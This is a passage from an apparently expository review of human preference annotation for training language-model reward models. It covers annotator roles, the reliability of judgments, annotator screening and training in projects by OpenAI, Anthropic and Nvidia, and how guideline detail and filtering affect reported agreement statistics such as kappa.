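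Coyne places InstructGPT in the category of "extension", because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's project fits the category of "evidence" better, because Anthropic chose annotators for the sophistication of their conversations and did not remove those who disagreed with its researchers. The project did not give annotators "authority", since they were not a representative sample and Anthropic never committed to following their decisions.

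Annotators' judgments can serve as both evidence and authority. People can have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random from the public. Authority and extension are incompatible, because annotators who must match the designers cannot overrule them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want to track a fact or the community's opinion.

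Coyne says that an unclear role leads to fragmentation, in which some annotators guess what the company wants, others report their own opinion, and all of their choices enter the same dataset. Suppose a hundred annotators, told only to choose the better response, see a request for a joke about a politician. Response A tells the joke and response B politely declines. Forty annotators assume that the company would want to avoid politics and choose B. The other sixty choose the response they like, with 45 choosing A and 15 choosing B.

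In total, 45 people choose A and 55 choose B, so the fitted reward gap is log(45/55), or about −0.2, which favors declining. Among those who gave their own preference, the gap would be log(45/15), or about +1.1, which favors the joke. The combined figure measures neither company policy nor public taste. Nobody can separate the two groups afterwards, because a vote for B looks the same whatever the reason.

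Mixed roles can also obscure who is responsible. Coyne argues that if a developer says the public chose a model's behavior, but selected and corrected annotators until they matched company policy, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it controlled.

Coyne recommends dividing the annotation by subject instead of choosing one role for everything. The developer may decide whether its assistant sounds excited or neutral, since tone has no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in its own product. People with relevant knowledge should judge the right dose of a medicine. Offensiveness depends on community standards, and the public should perhaps have binding input on whether the assistant takes sides in a political controversy. This would require several sets of instructions and annotators, and the developer would still have to decide how to weigh the judgments when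 they conflict.

### Whether minimal instructions capture raw intuitions

The case for minimal instructions depends on annotators already having preferences that a simple question can reveal. One way to test this is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response as before in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

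A rough calculation shows how much noise this implies. Leave ties aside, and suppose that each person has a settled preference about each pair and that any single judgment matches it with probability q. Two judgments agree when both match the settled preference or both miss it, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68

which gives q = 0.8. One judgment in five would then misreport the person's preference, and even a perfect model of that person would predict only 80% of the labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreement between annotators is really disagreement within each annotator.

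The calculation also assumes that the annotator has a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often lack one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. A greeting gives little basis for a preference, so the researchers treat these ratings as carrying no information. Another person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced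 at first and then evasive. The researchers classified 44 cases in which ratings had shifted by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. Because they classified only ratings that had shifted this much, these counts don't show how common the problem is.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation. They also accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The doubt about whether preferences are stable applies mainly to close calls and contested values, where developers might most want people's intuitions.

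Annotators may answer consistently but mean different things by the same word, and repeating a question cannot reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If people want different assistants, the developer might train the model to adapt to each of them, but if they only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

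An annotator without a standard has to invent one, and a short definition does not prevent this. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on labeling hate speech, people who received a brief definition disagreed with each other roughly as much as people who were asked for their personal feelings.

The standards that annotators invent can be seen in the data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find recurring differences between paired responses, then estimated how each difference affected a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. Among Arena voters, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points compared with refusing. Anthropic's longer instructions endorsed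 polite refusals, which Arena's do not mention. But the annotators and their requests also differed, so the instructions may explain only part of the contrast.

The preferences that annotators can express also depend on the responses they see. A person who cares about the environment, for example, cannot show it by choosing between two replies that both ignore the subject. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with another dataset, Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model, instructed to write four replies with diverse values, so its responses differed more in substance, such as whether they stressed environmental concerns.

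## Selecting, training and calibrating annotators

Long guidelines and one-line questions both leave room for interpretation, so the labels also depend on who the annotators are and how they learn the task. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a review of how machine-learning papers describe their labeled data, counts a video or detailed manual as instructions, and as training only a process in which annotators can get feedback or discuss the task. By that definition, 11 of 74 papers (15%) described any training. A later review, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), found training in 18% of cases and feedback to annotators in 8%, though the reviewers assume that many projects provided both without reporting it.

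### Two summarization projects

OpenAI began supervising its annotators closely after a disappointing result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave labelers a few lines of instructions and asked them to pick the best of four machine-written summaries of a Reddit post or news article. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, handled quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and hid those items in the freelancers' work as a test. Freelancers who did badly lost the job.

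The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, but labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. They suspected that many labelers mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The hidden test could not reliably catch this because it compared freelancers with Scale's trusted labelers, who might have had the same habit. Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so a poor labeler could affect the model before anyone noticed.

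In OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches and trained labelers to match the researchers' judgments. Labelers chose between two summaries rather than among four. The table gives agreement rates from both projects, including those for a 2019 task in which labelers chose the most positive continuation of a story.

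| Who agreed | Story continuations, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% | 73% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If labelers and researchers apply the same standard with equal care, pairs of labelers, pairs of researchers and mixed pairs should all agree about equally often. If the labelers are less careful, mixed pairs should agree more often than pairs of labelers but less often than pairs of researchers. The story continuations fit that pattern. With the 2019 summaries, however, mixed pairs agreed less often than pairs within either group, which suggests that each group had its own standard.

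By 2020 the three figures were nearly the same. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which makes the two years easier to compare. Kappa between researchers was about 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the researchers had not become more consistent. Between researchers and labelers, it rose from 0.17 to 0.46. The summaries also differed between the two years, so training may not explain the whole increase.

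The 2020 figure for researchers comes from a subset that they had labeled more heavily. On that subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another.

### Recruitment and screening

InstructGPT's prompts covered many more subjects than the summaries had, and some were sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who would recognize harmful content and understand what different groups might find offensive. They recruited through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform, and assessed candidates in four ways:

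- **Flagging sensitive speech.** Candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
- **Writing responses.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that required some tact, and researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
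- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team with broad coverage.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags, 75% agreement on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI made the final, partly subjective choice from anonymized results.

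A 75% cutoff is demanding, given that the summarization researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time. It is also imprecise on a short test. If the ranking test has 50 comparisons, a candidate needs 38 matches to pass. Someone who would match the researchers 70% of the time in the long run still has a 22% chance of passing, and someone who would match them 80% of the time has a 19% chance of failing. On the flagging test, a candidate who flags nothing still scores 75% if only a quarter of the items are sensitive. Using several tests and soft cutoffs reduces both problems.

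Anthropic selected annotators without testing whether they agreed with its researchers. It invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to its models. It then reviewed the people who had produced the most data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also judge replies better. Writing was easier to check than judgment, and the method did not require annotators to share the researchers' opinions. They later measured 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, but this figure does not test the conjecture because it does not compare strong writers with weak ones.

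How annotators are paid also affects their work. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, so their labelers had one less reason to rely on quick checks like the one Ziegler and colleagues suspected.

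### Onboarding, practice and questions

Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

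This practice taught labelers things that the guidelines did not contain. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but gave no firm rules for trading one against another. Labelers were expected to learn this through practice and feedback. Suppose one summary of a post about a first date leaves out the plan to cycle to the beach, and another includes it but reads awkwardly. The instructions favor completeness only in general terms, so the labeler learns from the researchers' answers how much awkwardness is too much. The published instructions therefore contain only part of the standard.

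During the main work, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story. They could also ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with researchers on video calls. For a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second labeler give detailed feedback on a task, and the first labeler could respond.

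Discussion can greatly increase agreement. The researchers in Stiennon's project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Some of that increase may come from one person noticing a mistake that another had missed, and some from one person giving way, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much came from each.

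Ouyang and colleagues also trained new labelers and answered their questions in a chat room. They kept the team to about 40 people, partly because frequent communication is easier with a small group working full time. Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey, and most said they enjoyed the work and appreciated how much the researchers communicated.

Nvidia used a more formal process for HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset in which annotators rated responses one at a time. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that candidates first completed preliminary assignments, including an English test, and then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. About 200 people in the United States worked on the project. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Nvidia then made its own checks. A course and test are easier to repeat with a large workforce than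 daily conversation with researchers, but they give annotators fewer chances to question the standard.

### Continuing checks and removal

Annotators can change their standards as they gain experience, a problem that Stiennon and colleagues call "labeler drift." To detect it, they included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. A large change in how often annotators chose the human summary would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check would not detect a change that affected both kinds of summary equally, such as a growing dislike of long sentences.

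Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. OpenAI used the shared questions to measure agreement and to show labelers where they had disagreed with others. Researchers occasionally labeled comparisons as well. The researchers kept good labelers throughout the project and fired those who performed worst.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from people with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than dropping them. A labeler who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still provides some information when a reward model is trained on many labels. These annotators had already passed a test and received regular feedback, so the result does not show that firing weaker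 annotators was pointless.

Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments, which were more repeatable, when testing reward models. The stricter filter makes more sense for testing than for training, because a wrong label in a test set makes a good model look worse, while a weak label in a training set may still help.

Another option is to have several people judge each comparison. In Stiennon's study, taking the most common answer among three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually paid for one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

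Developers may also be able to detect careless work from the way annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A developer could use this back-and-forth reading to find comparisons that need another opinion, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss someone, since a careful person may hesitate over a hard choice.

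### Why unscreened labelers agreed more

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the labelers who trained it. The second group took no screening test and produced no training data. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labelers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

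This result is awkward for anyone who screens annotators to increase agreement, but the second group may have had easier comparisons. The screened team ranked responses for training, mostly from closely related models. The second group only did evaluations, which included comparisons between InstructGPT and the much weaker GPT-3. In the summarization project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. A different mix of comparisons could therefore produce a five-point gap between two equally good groups.

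Screening may also have increased disagreement. OpenAI looked for people who noticed sensitive content, and it wanted the team to cover a wide range of cultural groups. Two labelers who both miss an insulting reference won't disagree over it, but if only one recognizes it, they may rank the same two responses differently.

The unscreened labelers may instead have relied more on obvious features, such as length or polish, which different people tend to judge alike. The copied summaries of 2019 show that labelers can rely on the same shortcut.

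Whether screening is worthwhile depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI could have tested them by giving both groups the same comparisons and also measuring each group's agreement with researchers. If the gap disappeared, the mix of comparisons would be the likely cause. If the unscreened labelers still agreed more with one another but less with the researchers, they would probably be applying a different standard. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so they at least recognized the large difference in quality.

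### Specialist annotators

As models improved, developers needed people who could judge harder work. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions into three specialist pools and one general pool. Specialists needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

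Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This suggests the companies thought specialists were worth the cost, though it does not measure how much better the specialists' labels are.

Such a large workforce cannot work like InstructGPT's team of 40. HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators, so the average person contributed only about 20 to 30 of the judgments behind the released data. Nvidia relied on entry requirements, guidelines and filtering the judgments afterward. For each comparison, it kept the three judgments that were closest together and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart.

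Suppose five people compare two answers on Nvidia's scale, which runs from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and give scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. Nvidia keeps 2, 2 and 1 and rounds their average to get the final label, 2. The discarded −3 could be a mistake by someone who misread the question, or it could be the best judgment of the five, made by the only person who noticed a serious error in the second answer.

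The released data has a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and a filter that removes disagreement. Because of that filter, the figure is weak evidence of how well recruitment worked. The pools with professional requirements agreed about as much as the general one, with a kappa of 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, compared with 0.896 for general tasks. However, the pools had different tasks, and specialists may be more accurate without agreeing more.

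Subject experts may still not know how a developer wants responses judged. For example, a programmer may prefer compact code, while the HelpSteer3 guidelines call for enough comments to make code readable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends training experts too, but found only one publication that mentioned doing so.

### Controlled tests of training

Most accounts of annotator training come from projects that changed the people, the instructions and the tasks at the same time. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a controlled test of training alone. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to decide whether stories, news articles and recipes were the work of a person or of GPT-3. Each participant judged five texts. One group had no training, and the other groups received one of three short kinds:

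- instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar or style;
- three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation;
- three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, followed by the same explanations.

The table shows the results for 390 people in each group. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance level.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" | Agreement across the three kinds of text |
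|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers. Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The same training made people much more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only five. Such an increase in confidence could mislead a developer who gives more weight to confident labels.

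Training led people to pay attention to more useful features of the texts, but they often still reached the wrong answer. In a sample of their explanations, the share of reasons that concerned a text's content rose from 25% without training to 50% with practice texts, while the share that concerned form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

Higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy either. With written instructions, agreement on stories was 0.11, the highest in the experiment, but accuracy was only 50%. With practice texts, agreement was 0.06 and accuracy was 57%. Clark and colleagues could measure accuracy because they knew the source of every text. Most preference comparisons have no known correct answer, so a developer who sees agreement rise cannot tell whether the labels have improved.

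The experiment tested only a few minutes of training, much less than OpenAI gave its labelers. Longer calibration seems to have helped in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025). Two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories related to psychological defenses. They labeled ten conversations at a time, then met to discuss disagreements and revise the definitions. Kappa was 0.43 in the second round, after the researchers simplified the procedure, and rose to 0.64 in the third and 0.67 in the fourth. It was 0.64 when the pair labeled the full set of 200 conversations.

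This study had no control group, and the definitions improved along with the annotators' understanding of them. In the final stage, both annotators also saw suggestions from the same software, which may have raised their agreement. Neither experiment compared reward models trained on labels from trained and untrained people, so neither can show whether training annotators improves an assistant.

### When agreement with researchers is circular

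OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to select labelers, correct them and judge the quality of their labels. High agreement at the end of this process is partly a result of the selection, and is evidence only that the labelers apply the researchers' standard, which could itself be wrong.

Suppose 100 candidates take the 50-item test described earlier, and many of its items depend on how cautious an assistant should be. Forty candidates are as cautious as the researchers and match their answers 85% of the time. The other sixty prefer a bolder assistant and match 60% of the time. With a 75% cutoff, about 39 of the cautious candidates and one of the others pass. The new team will agree closely with the researchers and with one another, but readers who see only the team's agreement rate won't know that most candidates preferred a bolder assistant.

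This is not an objection if the researchers' standard is the target. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were good "according to our judgments" and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The labelers were an extension of the researchers, in Coyne's sense, so matching the researchers' judgments was the right test. Ouyang and colleagues were similarly open about whose preferences their model reflected, and added that receiving the instructions as part of a paid job also influenced labelers' choices.

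Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels are probably the wrong "gold standard" for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that developers should hire labelers for those tasks from the groups the technology affects. A developer who took that advice could still screen candidates for careful work by asking questions with checkable answers or showing them the same pair of responses twice, while leaving contested questions out of the test.

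## How guideline detail changes agreement between annotators

Most projects that lengthened their guidelines also changed the annotators, the training or the responses, so it is hard to tell what effect the longer guidelines had. Röttger and colleagues varied only the instructions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

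One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
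| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed 74% of the time, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance alone, because one label was roughly four times as common as the other.

The short-definition group helps show whether the detailed guidelines raised agreement or whether people simply agree more when a question asks about criteria instead of feelings. This group was also asked about criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than members of the personal-feeling group did. Telling people to apply a standard therefore had no measurable effect on agreement until the researchers explained the standard in detail. The two low-agreement groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them, so Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to rely on their own views.

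The experiment compared one set of guidelines with one short definition, so it doesn't show how much detail is enough. It also measured only agreement, not whether the labels matched what the guidelines' writers intended. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found a similar pattern when crowdworkers annotated explanations for the same examples under several sets of instructions. People with vague instructions agreed with each other much less, and giving them example annotations did not solve the problem.

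### From classifying posts to comparing responses

Evidence from hate-speech labeling applies only indirectly to comparing responses. A classification guideline can often settle a whole class of cases with one rule, such as a rule that quoting a slur to criticize it is not hateful. In a comparison, each response may break a different rule, and the annotator has to decide which fault is worse. An order of priorities like the one in the InstructGPT instructions only partly settles this.

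Responses are also much longer than Twitter posts, so annotators can more easily miss a factual error. A rule about factual errors cannot produce agreement if only one of two annotators notices the error. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, annotators may disagree even if they know the guidelines well.

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the same annotators did both kinds of task on about 120 examples. Their agreement was 0.84 on whether a response was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two responses was better. The comparison is rough because the second figure merges slight and clear preferences and gives half credit when only one annotator chose a tie. The gap fits the view that comparisons are harder to agree on, and there is little reason to expect guidelines to raise agreement on them as sharply as they did for hate speech.

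### What raised kappa in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset for which about 1,000 annotators rated responses on five-point scales. During the project, Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791.

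Clearer guidelines were only one of the changes behind these figures:

| Stage | Kappa for helpfulness | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | Starting point |
| After improvements | 0.706 | Nvidia and Scale AI clarified edge cases, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings, reviewed every annotation at least twice, and removed the work of annotators who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with others |
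| Post-processing | 0.791 | Nvidia dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points |

The last increase, from 0.706 to 0.791, came entirely from filtering. The earlier, larger increase followed both the clarified guidelines and several other changes that could have raised kappa on their own. By the end, Nvidia and Scale AI had excluded about half of the annotations.

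Filtering alone can raise agreement, as a companion dataset shows. While rating the HelpSteer2 responses, annotators also stated which one they preferred, on the −3 to 3 scale that HelpSteer3 later used. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for these raw preferences. Keeping the three closest judgments of each pair, and dropping pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

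The guidelines played no part in that increase, because the researchers were filtering judgments they had already collected. The first step of filtering added 0.35, compared with 0.24 for all of the "improvements" to HelpSteer2. The two datasets use different scales, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the effect of the guidelines. But an increase as large as HelpSteer2's can happen without better guidelines.

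*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for pairs that Nvidia had excluded because annotators disagreed. The study inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their two helpfulness scores and found a kappa of only 0.389. If the clarifications were the main cause of the improvement, one might expect higher agreement in the unfiltered data. The guidelines may still have helped, since a difference between two ratings is noisier than a single rating, and the unfiltered data may include work from before the clarifications.

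When a project reports results for each person, it is easy to separate the effect of calibration from the effect of removing reviewers. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) lists how often seven reviewers matched a gold standard before and after a round of calibration. Their average rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. The researchers then excluded the reviewer with the lowest overall score, the only one who had got worse, which raised the average after calibration to 78.8%. Removing one person therefore accounts for 1.4 of the apparent gain of 5.2 percentage points.

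### How filtering produces a high kappa

HelpSteer3 has a kappa of 0.890, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after the same kind of filtering.

Suppose five annotators give a comparison scores of −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. Two prefer the first response and three prefer the second, so both annotators prefer the same response in only four of the ten possible pairs. The average squared distance between the scores in a pair, which quadratic-weighted kappa uses to measure disagreement, is 6.6. The mean score is 0.4, which rounds to a tie.

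Nvidia's rule keeps +1, +2 and +2. All three remaining annotators prefer the second response, and the average squared distance falls to 0.67. The mean becomes 1.67, which rounds to 2, or "better". The dataset therefore records a clear preference with no dissent, although the original five annotators split three to two.

The rule for dropping comparisons can only remove those with three or four scores, so it would never remove this one, which has five. Annotators cannot choose a tie, so at least three of the five must prefer the same response, and scores on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. HelpSteer2-Preference gives the example of −3, −1, +2 and +3. The closest three scores, −1, +2 and +3, span four points, so Nvidia drops the comparison.

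A filtered kappa reveals little about guidelines. If five people chose their scores at random, their raw kappa would be zero. Keeping only the closest three scores from each of the 7,776 possible sets of five would raise it to about 0.89 (or about 0.83 if the software counts −1 and +1 as neighboring scores). Random scoring could therefore produce nearly the same figure as HelpSteer3.

A kappa calculated after filtering mostly reflects the effect of the filter, so the kappa from before filtering is needed to judge how well annotators understood the guidelines. Nvidia's annotators were clearly not guessing, since raw agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference was well above chance and reward models trained on HelpSteer3 performed well on benchmarks. Many HelpSteer3 comparisons may also have had only three or four scores, in which case random answers would often have failed the filter.

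### Why published agreement rates cannot be ranked

Comparing agreement across projects may be misleading as a way to judge the effect of guideline detail. Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" for themselves and measured 63% agreement, while OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers had more definite instructions and agreed 72.6% of the time. HelpSteer3 had even longer guidelines and a kappa of 0.890. Researchers do compare agreement across projects. *TaP* (2025), for example, reports that its human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons and presents this as better than the 60% to 75% found in other work.

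The subject of the prompts affects agreement even when the guidelines stay the same. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.428 overall and ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. A project with many legal questions could therefore report higher agreement than one with many art questions, even if both used the same instructions.

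Agreement also depends on the models that write the responses. *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (2024) asked people to rate sentences written by language models. They used their individual judgment for an overall rating and a common standard for specific criteria. Agreement on both kinds of rating was fairly low for French and Indonesian, and fairly high for Tetun, a language spoken in Timor-Leste. The researchers think this was because the mistakes in Tetun were more obvious. If they are right, the quality of the sentences affected agreement more than whether people applied a common standard.

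The answer format also affects agreement. The annotators in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) had a scoring rubric, a model answer and a 30-minute training session, yet gave exactly the same score only 52.2% of the time. This is lower than Anthropic's 63%, but they chose among five scores, where uniform guessing would produce 20% agreement, compared with 50% for a choice between two responses.

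The choice of statistic can make the same answers look reliable or unreliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time to one question about whether a response was complete. Agreement on that question was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by Gwet's AC1.

The difference comes from how each statistic estimates chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa takes this to be how often two people would match if they gave each answer at its overall rate, which here is 0.118² + 0.882², or 79%. AC1 uses 2 × 0.118 × 0.882, or 21%, because it assumes that people rarely guess when one answer is so common. Raw agreement was about 88%, so kappa is about (0.88 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) and AC1 is about (0.88 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21).

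Longer guidelines may go with lower agreement across projects, because developers tend to write more rules where the cases are hard. A simple ranking of projects could therefore understate the effect of guidelines as easily as exaggerate it.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared more and less detailed guidelines on the same pairs of model responses. To run one, researchers could randomly assign annotators to a one-line question, a short definition or full guidelines, show everyone the same pairs, and measure agreement before any filtering. They would also need to check the choices against something other than the guidelines, such as known factual errors, to see whether higher agreement brought better judgments.

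For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge model-written legal work, sometimes by scoring each document against a detailed rubric and sometimes by choosing the better of two. Agreement on the rubric scores was 0.442, which they describe as moderate. They could not calculate a comparable figure for the choices, because two lawyers judged the same pair in only three cases. The two methods also differ in more than their level of detail, since one produces scores and the other a choice.

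*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which experts had scored the same model responses both as a whole and with a list of yes/no questions. It measured how well people agreed with AI graders, not with one another.

The closest match in design used language models instead of human annotators. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models score the same texts under several versions of a rubric. They identified the clauses that produced the most disagreement, had one of the five models rewrite them more clearly, and tested the new rubric on three datasets that people had already labeled. As a control, they had other clauses, chosen at random, rewritten in the same way.

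On news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Agreement among the models did not detectably change on medical conversations, and on general chat it rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest gain they would count. People may respond differently to clearer wording, but the result on summaries shows that model judges can agree more without becoming more accurate.

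### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Annotators can also agree because they share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this among their lawyers. They had instructed a model to write each document at one of three quality levels. The lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

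The researchers then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker document in each pair with a version longer than the excellent one. The share choosing the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, half of that fall, or 13.3 percentage points, is the benefit of being longer. That is about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance.

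Longer legal work may be better because it can cover more exceptions, so a preference for length is not necessarily a mistake. But annotators who always chose the longer document would have agreed perfectly with each other and matched the intended ranking in nearly every case. Guidelines can prevent or create such shared shortcuts. If a guideline tells annotators to reward "thorough" responses and they all interpret this as "long", agreement will rise and the reward model will learn to favor length.

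### Disagreement that guidelines should not hide

Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagree about responses in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone chose a tie or a slight preference. This was true of 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

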